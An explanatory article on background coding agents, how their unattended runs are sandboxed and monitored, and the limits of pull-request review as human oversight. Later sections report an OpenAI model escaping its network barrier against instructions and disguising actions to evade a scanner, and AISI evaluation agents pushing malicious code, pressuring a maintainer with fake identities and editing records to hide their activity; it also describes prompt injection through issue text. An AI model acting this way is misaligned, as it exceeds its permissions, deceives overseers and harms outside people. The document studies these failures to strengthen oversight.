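# Background coding agents and the move of human oversight to pull request review

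## Pull requests and the arrival of background coding agents

A background coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task, works on it unattended on a remote machine and returns a finished code change. Vendors and researchers also call these agents asynchronous, because the person who sets the task need not be present while the agent works. The agent usually submits its change as a pull request, a proposal that other people can inspect before accepting it into the codebase. Programmers used pull requests to check one another's work long before AI systems could open them. When several vendors released background agents within a few weeks of each other in the spring of 2025, the pull request became the main place, and in some projects the only place, where a person looks at what an agent has done.

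An interactive agent, by contrast, works while the developer watches and can permit or refuse each action (step approval). With a background agent, the developer gives up step approval and relies on final review, in which a human judges the finished pull request rather than the steps that led to it. Whether this is a good trade depends largely on what happens to a pull request before it is merged into the program.

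### One small change, from branch to merge

In June 2025 Simon Willison, an independent developer who keeps a dated public log of AI coding tools, had a cosmetic bug on his blog. When someone shared a link to one of his posts on social media, the preview card showed raw Markdown, the punctuation that marks links and emphasis in plain text. The fix changed two page templates and added one test. Although this change is very small, it goes through the same stages as a large one.

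A developer making the repair by hand would start a branch, a separate line of work where she can edit files without changing the main version. She would then edit the templates and record the edit as a commit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economics working paper on AI coding tools, defines a commit as a set of related changes with a brief description, which the project can later reverse. She might commit the template edits and the test separately. Once the branch contains the whole repair, she would open a pull request to tell the others on the project that the work is ready to inspect.

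The others mostly look at the diff, a line-by-line display of what the pull request adds and removes. Here it would contain the altered template lines and the new test. A diff leaves out whatever the developer tried and abandoned. Around the same time, the hosting platform runs the project's automatic checks, called continuous integration or CI. It builds the software, runs the tests and perhaps scans for security faults. If the repair has broken something that an older test covers, the pull request shows a failure. The checks catch only the problems somebody wrote a check for, so they cannot establish whether stripping out the Markdown was the right repair.

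The reviewer, on most teams a colleague of the author, answers that question by reading the diff and either requesting changes or approving it. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds it to the main version of the code. If the change later turns out to be a mistake, the usual fix is a revert, a new change that undoes the merged one. Many teams set up their repository (where a project's files and their history are stored) so that the platform blocks a merge until the checks pass and a second person approves. A project's owners can leave these settings off, and a one-person blog has no second person to approve changes.

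Codex, OpenAI's background agent, wrote this repair. Willison described the fault, told Codex to include passing tests, and left it to work for 4 minutes and 12 seconds. It returned the edited templates and the test, and the preview cards on his posts then showed clean text. Willison's part was to describe the problem and judge the result.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools by how much of this sequence each tool takes over. Their first generation is autocomplete, which became widely available with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. The tool proposes the next few lines as the developer types, and she accepts or ignores them. She still decides what every line should do and assembles the commits and the pull request herself.

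Interactive agents form the second generation and date, in this scheme, from early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its own work. The developer monitors the agent, reviews intermediate results, approves proposed changes and remains responsible for bringing them into the codebase. *Coding for the Future Agentic World* (addyo, 2025), a practitioner's essay, describes this way of working in the terminal. The agent planned the work, then carried it out, stopping for confirmation before big changes or potentially damaging commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, asked the user a yes/no question before it applied an edit or ran a test suite. The writer recalls being nervous at first because the agent changed code faster than a person could fully follow.

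With the third generation, background agents, the developer assigns something larger: a feature, a bug fix, a refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does). The agent plans and carries out the work on a cloud machine with little or no further contact. When it has finished, the developer gets a notification and can ask for revisions or merge. In outline, the scheme divides the labour like this:

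| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Background agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Developer, with suggestions | Agent, while the developer watches | Agent |
| Making commits | Developer | Developer, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Opening the pull request | Developer | Developer, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Reviewing and merging | People | People | People |

The bottom row is less certain than it looks. In their formal model, Demirer and colleagues call a stage partly automated if the AI's output is useless until a human has reviewed it, and fully automated if it needs no review. They class interactive agents as partly automating code writing. For background agents they enter "partial/full" at every stage up to and including the pull request, although elsewhere in the paper they write that agent pull requests (pull requests whose code an agent wrote) still need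 human review before a merge. The "partial/full" entry is probably more accurate than that statement, because a reviewer who reads only the final diff never looks at the individual commits, and whether anyone reads the diff depends on the project's settings and the people involved.

The economists caution that the boundary between their two categories of agent has blurred. Codex and Claude Code can both work in either mode. A developer may work back and forth with the agent on a small task in the morning, then assign it a larger one in the afternoon that returns as a pull request. In practice, the modes differ more in task size and amount of supervision than in technology. "Background agent" therefore describes a way of using a product at least as much as it describes a product, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to count background agents.

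Some cases fall between interactive and background agents. Willison and addyo both describe engineers who run several terminal agents side by side on their own machines. These are formally interactive agents, but someone with five of them open is not following any one closely, and addyo concedes that a person cannot effectively review ten changes at once.

### The launches of 2024 and 2025

Devin, from the start-up Cognition, was the forerunner of background coding agents. Co-founder Scott Wu (2024) announced it on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, writing that it could build alongside the user or "independently complete tasks for you to review". Working independently was an ambitious aim at the time. In Cognition's own tests, Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark that draws on real issues in open-source projects. This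 was a large advance on the previous best unassisted result of 1.96%, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven.

Devin went on general sale that December, at $500 a month for a team. Cognition told customers in *Devin is now generally available* (2024) that they could start a task from Slack and review the resulting pull request "whenever convenient". The company advised them to give Devin tasks they already knew how to do themselves, tell it how to test its work and keep sessions under about three hours. Cognition also published sample runs on well-known open-source projects, and in several of them its staff had tidied up the agent's code by hand.

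The large vendors and Cursor, the most popular AI code editor, followed in May 2025, almost together. Cursor came first, going by the date on its changelog. *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025), dated 10 May, announced an early preview of agents that ran in their own remote environments. It assured users that during a run they could check an agent's status, send it a follow-up or take over at any point. Cursor had found the agents useful for small fixes, investigations and "first drafts of medium-sized PRs", which users would be expected to read.

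OpenAI released Codex as a research preview on 16 May. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) is firmer about review than any of the other announcements, calling it essential for users to "manually review and validate all agent-generated code" before integrating or running it. To make that feasible, Codex supplied excerpts from its terminal logs and test results so that users could trace what the agent had done. Users of the first version could not correct the agent's course once it had started, so they could not usefully object until the task ended.

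SiliconANGLE's *At Build, Microsoft introduces GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025) reported that GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's code, announced its Copilot coding agent on 19 May at Microsoft's Build conference. A developer assigned an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature) to Copilot just as she would assign it to a colleague. The agent opened a draft pull request, added commits as it worked and tagged her for review at the end. GitHub built some of the human check into the product rather than only recommending it. The agent could push code only to branches it had created, and the person who requested the work could not approve it. The automatic checks, which usually run before human review, would not start until a person allowed them to.

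Google opened its agent, Jules, to the public on 20 May, after a limited preview the previous December. In *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, Korevec (2025) described a process in which part of the human review came before coding. Jules presented a plan before changing any code, and the user could modify that plan before or during the run. At the end, Jules presented the plan, its reasoning and a diff. By then, Willison was remarking that everyone seemed to be releasing assistants that attach to a GitHub account and submit pull requests.

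In June, Cursor extended its background agent from the preview group to all users. The same release, *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*, introduced Bugbot, an automated reviewer that uses AI to comment on pull requests. Cursor was now selling both an agent that opens pull requests and a tool that reviews them.

Anthropic was the last of this group to launch, on 20 October. Its *Claude Code on the web* (2025) offered cloud sessions that users could follow and steer while they ran, and that automatically created pull requests with "clear change summaries". The announcement presented these features as a way to ship faster and did not require anyone to review the result. Anthropic later renamed the product Cloud sessions, and it did not leave preview until 23 September 2026.

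These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and they contain different kinds of commitments. OpenAI's sentence is an instruction to the customer, and the launch announcement describes no way of enforcing it. GitHub does prevent requesters from approving their own agent's work, but it presented this rule as a way of honouring whatever "required reviews" rule a repository already had. In a repository with no such rule, it blocks very little. Google and Anthropic stressed the chance to intervene early or midway, which helps only users who are paying attention. The advice also changed as the risks grew. When OpenAI let Codex agents reach the internet in June 2025, its documentation, which Willison quoted, told users to "always review Codex's outputs and work log", apparently because reviewing the diff alone was not enough in that case.

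### Why vendors wanted agents to run unattended

The simplest reason is that background agents make developers wait. OpenAI said a Codex task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes and acknowledged that delegating to a remote agent took longer than editing interactively. This makes a background agent the better tool only if the developer does something else in the meantime, and the announcements accordingly describe the work to hand over as tedious. GitHub wrote of "time-consuming, but boring tasks" of low to medium complexity in well-tested codebases. OpenAI reported that its own engineers mostly offloaded repetitive, well-defined jobs, such as renaming and writing tests, that would otherwise have broken their concentration.

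A person who does not have to watch one agent can start several, and every vendor in the chronology marketed this ability. OpenAI recommended giving well-defined tasks to multiple agents simultaneously, and Cognition now invites customers to start as many Devins in parallel as they want. Step approval does not scale to several agents, because five agents that each stop for permission every minute or two would take up all of their user's time. Parallel work and unattended work are therefore nearly the same feature. The vendors claimed that working this way makes developers faster. Demirer and colleagues find large increases in coding activity but much smaller ones in released software.

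People can also assign tasks to unattended agents from outside a code editor. Devin accepted tasks from Slack, and GitHub's agent accepted them from the issue list or a phone. In August 2025 Linear, a tool for tracking bugs and planned work, began letting teams assign issues to Cursor's agent. According to Linear's *Cursor background agents* (2025), the agent then creates a branch, drafts a pull request and notifies the team when the work is ready for review. This lets more people start a code change. One of OpenAI's launch customers, the email company Superhuman, was letting product managers contribute small code changes without involving an engineer, "except for code review". The engineer reviewing such a change did not write or request it, and first sees it as a diff.

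Background coding agents would not have sold if they had failed at anything longer than a few minutes' work, but vendors could point to real progress on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. As this length grows, it becomes reasonable to leave an agent alone for longer, but accepting its work unread is still unsafe because, by definition, the model fails half of the tasks at that length.

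The vendors probably also wanted to sell more usage, though they did not advertise this motive and it is only an inference from their prices. At launch, GitHub announced that it would charge one "premium request", its billing unit, for every call the agent made to a model. Under such pricing, a customer who runs six long tasks at once spends far more than one who watches a single agent work. Cognition sold Devin to whole teams with no limit on the number of users.

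### How much work has moved

When OpenAI launched Codex, it predicted that asynchronous work with many agents would become the "de facto way engineers produce high-quality code". By late 2026, products for this kind of work exist and people use them in volume, but it is much harder to establish whether most coding work has shifted to them.

The most specific evidence comes from Cursor and describes its own development work. In February 2026 the company wrote that agents running on their own cloud machines created more than one-third of the pull requests it merged, and forecast that the vast majority of work would be done this way within a year. An undated second-hand notice, 0dev's *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated*, gives a later figure of 56%, up from 10% in December. This is consistent with the February figure, but a search found no statement of it by Cursor,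 so it is weak evidence. The February figure is firmer, but it describes the staff of a company that builds and sells the agents, who have every reason to use them and are unusually skilled at it. It also counts pull requests regardless of their length. Developers may have used interactive agents to write many of the remaining pull requests before opening them under their own names.

A search found no independent figure for the split between background and interactive work. Public GitHub data cannot easily supply one, because counts of agent pull requests miss every tool whose output does not arrive as an identifiable pull request. Willison pointed this out in October 2025, when he tried to make such a count. The tracking firm Amplifying has since had the same problem. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market*, a snapshot of 2 November 2026, found some public sign of an agent in 21% of the 1,805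 most recent public pull requests. That figure does not distinguish an agent that worked alone from one that a developer supervised throughout. The count is clearly biased for Cursor, because its background agent signs its work while edits made through the editor appear under the developer's name. Amplifying notes that the interactive part is invisible and that the count is a minimum.

Jules, Devin and Cursor's agents together made up less than 10% of the background-agent activity that Demirer and colleagues found on public repositories. Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent made up the great bulk of it. These shares cover only background agents, so they don't show how much work stays interactive. They do suggest caution about treating Cursor's experience as typical, although the ranking changes quickly. By the summer of 2026, Amplifying was recording more than twice as many daily pull requests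 from Cursor's agents as from Copilot's.

Meanwhile, the interactive and background modes have been converging, as OpenAI predicted in 2025. On the interactive side, GitHub (2026) reported that in May it had added a preview window to VS Code for people who want to complete tasks more than edit code, and had improved remote control of long agent sessions. On the background side, Willison, a heavy user of Anthropic's cloud agent, described in February 2026 how he looked at screenshots of a web page while the agent was still testing it, without waiting for the code to reach GitHub.

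Cursor's usage data for June 2026 point in the same direction. Only about a third of single-turn conversations with its cloud agents, the closest case to handing over a task and walking away, led to a pull request, though some of the others may have been questions that didn't need one. More than four in five conversations with twelve or more turns led to one. The share of these pull requests that people merged fell from 67% to 59% as conversations grew longer. These are again one vendor's figures for its own product. In much of the background work they cover, the user came back repeatedly before there was anything to review.

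"Shift" therefore fairly describes what the vendors offer and how Cursor's own engineers work. For software development as a whole, the public evidence supports only the weaker claim that developers now use background agents alongside interactive ones, in unknown proportions, and that many switch between the two within a single task.

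## How an unattended run works and what it can do before anyone reviews it

A background agent does many things during a run that never appear in the pull request. It reads files, installs software, runs commands and, if the settings permit, contacts outside services, perhaps with nobody watching. How much of the run the final review covers therefore depends on what the agent could do beforehand. GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code go through roughly the same stages, with some differences that matter for oversight.

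### From the task to a working machine

A run starts with a task in ordinary language, such as a request to correct the delivery date an online shop shows to a customer in Australia. A developer can give the task to GitHub's agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, by assigning it an issue, typing a request into a panel on GitHub's website, or mentioning it in a comment on an existing pull request. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* also describes automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new issue. Someone decides to set up the automation, but nobody then chooses to start each run.

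The agent receives the issue, the repository and any standing instructions the team keeps there. On a public project, strangers may have written some of this text and could use it for prompt injection, which means planting instructions that the agent then follows. GitHub therefore lets only people with write access to the repository start Copilot. It also withholds other people's comments from the agent and filters out hidden text.

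The developer can change the outcome most easily at this stage, by describing the fault well and explaining how to test the repair. She can also ask for a plan. Jules has worked from a plan since its launch, and GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in March that Copilot could draft a plan for her to review before it wrote any code. For complex tasks, Anthropic suggests working out the plan with Claude in the terminal, saving it to the repository and only then starting the unattended session.

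The vendor then creates a temporary computer for the task. Copilot works in an environment that runs on GitHub Actions, the service many projects use for their automatic checks, and GitHub destroys that environment when the session ends. Codex works in a container, a sealed-off space that behaves much like a separate machine. Claude Code gets a new virtual machine, which had roughly the power of an ordinary laptop in July 2026, judging by the figures in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. This separation protects the developer's own computer, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder deletes only a copy.

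Next, the machine copies the code. Codex copies the branch or commit the user selects. A Claude Code session started from the terminal normally clones the project from GitHub rather than from the developer's disk, so it lacks any commits she has not pushed and any tools or settings that exist only on her computer. The agent may therefore repair an older version of the date code than the one on her screen, and she may not notice until the diff comes back.

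Set-up commands, which the team writes in advance, then install the libraries the project needs. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex runs the set-up script with internet access and gives it any passwords or keys the team has stored as secrets. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this as a two-phase design in which the agent's phase is offline by default. The order is sensible because it keeps the network and the keys away from commands that a model generates. The separation is incomplete, though, because a set-up script usually downloads packages that strangers wrote.

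The resulting machine can build and test the shop's software. Codex keeps a copy of this prepared state for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks. A person could inspect it, but the process doesn't require anyone to.

### The working loop

The agent now runs commands in a loop. It searches for the code that formats dates, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. If the repository has an AGENTS.md file, Codex uses it to find the project's commands for testing and style checks. After the first few minutes, most of the agent's new input is the output of its earlier commands, plus anything it fetches from outside.

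The loop ends when the agent returns a result or reaches a limit. Copilot sessions stop after 59 minutes, and GitHub offers no way to extend them. Copilot can change only one repository per run, and it is limited to one branch at a time and one pull request per task.

Copilot also checks its own work before it finishes. By default, it scans the new code for security faults and any passwords in it, looks up new dependencies in a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and gets comments from an automated reviewer. It tries to fix what these tools find before a person needs to look at anything. A team can switch the tools off.

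A developer can intervene during the loop. On GitHub, she can read a session log of the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, steer the agent with follow-up prompts, or stop it. With Claude Code, a new message waits in a queue until Claude reads it, so a correction may arrive after the action it was meant to prevent. Claude can also ask a question and leave the session idle until she answers. Otherwise, the run continues whether or not anyone uses these controls.

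### The draft pull request, review and revision

The loop produces a set of changed files, which do not always become a pull request immediately. Codex shows its answer and a diff, and the user either opens a pull request or asks for more work. In Claude Code, the user can comment on individual lines of the diff, send the comments to Claude and create the pull request when satisfied.

Working with Copilot used to require opening a pull request at the start. Since March 2026, a developer who starts a task on GitHub's website can have Copilot work on a branch, read the full diff herself, and click a button to create a pull request when she wants to involve her colleagues. Tasks from Jira or Linear still go straight to a pull request. Final review may therefore begin privately, with the developer who requested the work. She can also discard a poor attempt without creating a pull request, so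 the attempt won't appear in pull request counts.

Any pull request Copilot opens is a draft, so colleagues can see that the work is unfinished. The agent can request a review, but only a person can mark the draft as ready, approve it or merge it.

By this point Copilot has probably run the tests on its own machine. The project's official checks have not started, because by default someone with write access must click "Approve and run workflows". This is a security measure, since the checks may have access to keys for other systems, and running them on the branch could expose those keys to the agent's code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises people to read the changes before they click, and to watch especially for edits to the files that define the checks.

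This click is a small human review partway through the process, and some teams found it a nuisance. GitHub acknowledged in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that waiting for a person slowed the feedback on whether tests pass. Administrators can now turn the requirement off, although it remains on by default. A team that does so gets its results sooner but loses a point at which someone was supposed to read the code before it ran with the project's permissions.

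The reviewer then mentions Copilot in a comment on the diff, perhaps to point out that the fix works for Sydney but breaks when the clocks change. The agent starts a new session on the same pull request, and GitHub carries over the context from the earlier one. The agent then adds further commits for her to review.

Anthropic offers a more automatic version called auto-fix. When a user turns it on, Claude watches the pull request for failed checks and review comments. It pushes a fix when it is confident in one. If a comment is ambiguous or concerns the software's architecture, it asks the user. Even the revision stage can therefore run unattended, so a reviewer may be exchanging comments with the agent while the colleague who requested the change has read neither the comments nor the new code.

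### The limits three products set

The three vendors restrict their agents in different places. The table summarizes their documentation as of late 2026. Where a cell refers to the repository's own rules, the guides that describe the agent's run contain no separate rule.

| | Copilot cloud agent | Codex cloud | Claude Code cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the run | Approved sites by default | Off by default | Approved sites by default |
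| Credentials | Simple pushes only, with no direct use of Git commands | Secrets removed before the agent starts | GitHub login and stored network secrets kept outside the machine |
| Branches the agent may write to | One branch per task | User opens the pull request from a finished diff | Any branch that GitHub's own rules leave open |
| Who may approve | Requester's approval does not count towards a required total | Repository's own rules | Repository's own rules |
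| Permission to run automatic checks | A person must click, unless an administrator waives it | Repository's own rules | Repository's own rules |
| Session record | Log, linked from each commit | Work log | Transcript, linked from commits and pull requests by default |

Codex is the strictest, blocking internet access by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users can allow chosen sites and limit the agent to types of request that normally only fetch data. Copilot and Claude Code start with a list of approved sites, mainly software package registries. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, its agents have internet access unless the customer restricts it.

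These network limits also have gaps. Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command line, not the set-up steps or the servers that connect the agent to outside tools. GitHub acknowledges that a sophisticated attack may get around the firewall. Claude Code's outside connectors and its GitHub traffic also bypass the list of approved sites. Even with network access disabled, Claude Code stays connected to Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the machine through that connection.

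Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub login on its own servers and adds it to requests after they leave the virtual machine. It can do the same for keys to other services, which it calls network secrets. The agent then cannot print a key or paste it into a file, which prevents a common kind of leak. But the agent can still do whatever the key permits. If a team stores a key that permits sending email to its customers, the agent can email them.

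Branch limits matter because an agent that can push directly to the main branch can change a project without a pull request. Copilot can push only to its assigned branch. In July 2026, Anthropic documented a similar limit for Claude Code, which could push only to the session's current working branch. By November, Anthropic's documentation stated that its system does not limit which branches a push can update, and referred users to GitHub's branch protection settings. Whether the product changed or the earlier description was wrong, a team that leaves its main branch unprotected cannot rely on Claude Code's own limits to force every change through a pull request.

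GitHub does not let people approve work they requested from their own agent. This rule also covers automations, because GitHub treats an automation's pull requests as the work of whoever created the automation. Claude Code acts on GitHub with the user's own credentials, so a pull request it creates presumably counts as the user's, and GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. A user who opens a pull request from a Codex diff probably can't approve it either.

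Session logs are the best record of what happened between the task and the diff. GitHub links to the log in every Copilot commit message and gives administrators a separate list of audit events. It also signs the commits, so a reviewer can be confident that they came from Copilot and that nobody altered them afterwards. In Anthropic's July documentation, Claude Code's commits and pull requests also linked to the session, although users could turn this off. Deleting a session permanently removes its data, so a reviewer who follows the link later may find nothing. Logs also help only if someone reads them, and for the date bug she would be choosing between a few changed lines and up to an hour of commands.

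### What a diff leaves out

The diff shows only the changes an agent made to the project's files. In the delivery-date example, the reviewer sees a few changed lines and a new test. She would see the same diff if the agent had also read every customer record it could reach, posted a question on a public forum or called a paid service forty times.

In an example from OpenAI's guide to internet access, a user asks Codex to fix an issue whose text includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. The command also sends the project's latest commit message to a stranger's server. Codex runs it to reproduce the bug and could then write a correct fix. Someone who read only the diff would see no sign of the leak and could reasonably approve the change. OpenAI advises users to read the work log to catch cases like this.

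Besides the diff, Copilot's pull requests show a warning when the firewall blocks a request, with the address and the command involved. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar address there has good reason to open the log. But requests to approved sites, or through tools the firewall does not cover, produce no warning.

An agent can also affect other systems by writing a comment. With auto-fix on, Claude may reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, in comments labeled as written by Claude Code. Some projects have automation that runs when a comment appears and may change live servers. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can trigger this automation and suggests considering whether to disable auto-fix in such repositories. Even without a malfunction or an attack, the servers could change while the pull request is still waiting for review, and the diff would not show it.

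Even a list of changed files can be incomplete while work is under way. Before Claude Code pushes its changes, its diff view can omit edits made by commands the agent ran, such as a program that reformats code. After a push, the view can omit any later changes. This is a much smaller problem, because only pushed commits can enter the pull request, but it could still mislead a developer who assumes the view shows every change on the machine.

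### Two incidents from 2026

In the two best-documented incidents, agents opened pull requests that nobody had authorised, though neither incident involved a commercial background coding agent doing ordinary work.

The first concerns an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the barrier that kept it off the public internet and opened the pull request. Earlier models had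 not found such a weakness and had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, which kept it from being merged, but several contestants had already read it and used the idea. Six successive world-record entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which found the pull request while another company, Prime Intellect, was testing the model on the same contest. The contest benefited, and the harm to OpenAI was probably slight. But if the pull request had contained something confidential, people could have read that too before OpenAI closed it.

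OpenAI also described a test in which the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and got around the scanner. The intent to evade the scanner was explicit in both its comments to the user and its recorded reasoning. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these.

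In the second, more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in August that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in one sustained line of activity.

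In the worst instance, an agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a public open-source project. It used invented identities to press a maintainer, who looks after the project and decides which contributions to merge, to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused. AISI has found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

This is an encouraging result for final review, because the code was deliberately harmful and came with social pressure to approve it. But the refusal affected only the code. The agent also tried to contact people directly, and some of its messages carried harmful files. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, which later agents found and used. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had interacted with. When someone questioned the pull request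 in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so reviewers should not rely on text that an agent can edit as a history of what it did.

The 10 in 122 figure can't be taken as a failure rate for coding products, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the vendors' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It had not specifically told them not to use the open internet or manipulate people. Some of the prompts also contained errors that made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. But in some runs an agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond them. AISI is also unsure when the agents were treating the situation as real and when they were treating it as part of a fictional test.

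The two cases indicate that final review can stop a bad change from being merged, as it did under difficult conditions in AISI's case, but cannot undo an action the agent has already taken. This limit hardly matters when a run affects only a private copy of some files, because the reviewer can throw the copy away. It matters more as the agent can reach more outside systems.

### Limits and monitoring during the run

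The strongest argument for limits is that they work even when no one is paying attention. A Codex agent with internet access off has no ordinary way to post on GitHub or write to a maintainer, whatever instructions it finds in an issue. Every action AISI counted took place on the live internet, which the institute had let agents access so they could download tools. AISI now plans to restrict access more finely and to require a justification each time it grants any.

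Limits can fail, as OpenAI found when its model spent an hour looking for a way around one. A shorter run gives an agent less time to search, so Copilot's 59-minute maximum may have some safety value, although GitHub presents it only as a constraint on task size. The protection is modest because a new session on the same pull request starts with the context of the last one. Limits also get in the way of useful work. For example, an agent without internet access can't read the current manual for a library. The teams that most want fast results have the most reason to loosen the settings.

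Monitoring during the run can catch some of what gets past the limits. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July and had shut everything down within an hour. The team caught it through general security monitoring that had not been built to watch this evaluation. AISI believes a purpose-built system could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is introducing one.

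Before restoring limited access to its long-running model, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. It may therefore stop an unwanted action that a session log would only help someone reconstruct afterwards.

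The evidence that the monitor works is thin so far. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It didn't say how many they caught or how often they raised false alarms, and it noted that the model doesn't always misbehave the same way when a situation is replayed. OpenAI judged the actions the safeguards missed to be low in severity, though some companies might disagree. In one case, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. As of 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since access returned several weeks earlier, which is a short record for a model meant to run for days or weeks.

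The first version of these safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is difficult because a monitor that rarely stops a run may miss a harmful sequence of actions, while constant stops bring back the permission requests that the user chose a background agent to avoid.

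## Approving each step compared with reviewing the finished change

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's delivery date assumes that the date should follow the warehouse's clock, when the owner wants it to follow the customer's. A developer who approves each step may notice the mistake when the agent asks to make its first edit. If she reviews only the finished change, she can't notice until the run is over, when the agent has already built the rest of the change on the same assumption. It has probably also written tests that expect the wrong date, so the tests pass.

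Step approval interrupts a developer for a few seconds at a time, at moments she can't choose, for as long as the run lasts, while final review takes one longer stretch when it suits her. If she followed the run closely, she saw the failed attempts and has some idea why the agent dropped an obvious fix. A final reviewer has the whole change in front of her but has to work out the reasons from the diff, the description and perhaps the log. Step approval doesn't guarantee close following, though, and a developer who approved forty separate commands may never have considered the change as a whole.

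If a team requires pull request review, a colleague still reviews the finished change even when a developer has approved each step of an interactive agent's work. In practice, the team is then choosing between two human checks and one.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a task has 20 steps, and each step independently has a 3% chance of a serious error. The chance that all 20 steps are free of serious errors is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so about 46% of such tasks contain at least one.

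Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 3% chance of containing an error. About 46% of such tasks would contain at least one error. If an attentive developer approves each step and catches 80% of the errors, the chance that a given step contains an error she misses is 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6%, and the chance of at least one such miss in 20 steps is about 11%. If a reviewer instead checks only the finished change and catches 60% of the faulty tasks, about 18% of all tasks would be approved with an error.

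| Human check | Calculation | Tasks with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.97²⁰ | 46% |
| Attentive step approval, catching 80% of errors | 1 − 0.994²⁰ | 11% |
| Final review, catching 60% of faulty tasks | 0.46 × 0.40 | 18% |
| Routine step approval, catching 30% of errors | 1 − 0.979²⁰ | 35% |
| Attentive step approval, then final review | 0.11 × 0.40 | 5% |
| Routine step approval, then final review | 0.35 × 0.40 | 14% |

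Step approval works better than final review when the developer checks each step attentively, but much worse when the developer approves steps out of routine. The two methods perform equally well when the developer catches about two-thirds of the errors as they arise. The last two rows rest on the optimistic assumption that the final reviewer is just as good at finding errors that got past the first check, though those errors are probably harder to see.

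The calculation leaves out rework. When a task contains an error, the first one occurs on average between the ninth and tenth steps, so the agent takes about ten more steps before a reviewer sees the finished change. Some of that later work may have to be discarded. An attentive person approving each step can stop the agent as soon as the error occurs.

It also leaves out parallel runs, which favour final review. A developer running three agents finishes three times as much work but might also make more mistakes in total, because three tasks with an 18% failure rate produce more faulty changes than one task with an 11% rate.

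Irreversible actions strongly favor approving each step. The table counts a leaked password and a wrong date as one error each, but only the date can still be corrected at final review. Real errors are also not independent, since a mistaken assumption in step 3 tends to reappear in steps 4 to 20. This gives a step approver more chances to spot it, although each repetition may make it look more normal.

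### What people do with permission prompts

The best data on whether step approval is more attentive or routine in practice come from Anthropic. Claude Code's permission prompts stayed on by default until August 2026, although Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had acknowledged in March that the prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

As users gain experience, they more often let the agent work without approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action automatically approved in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic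 interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

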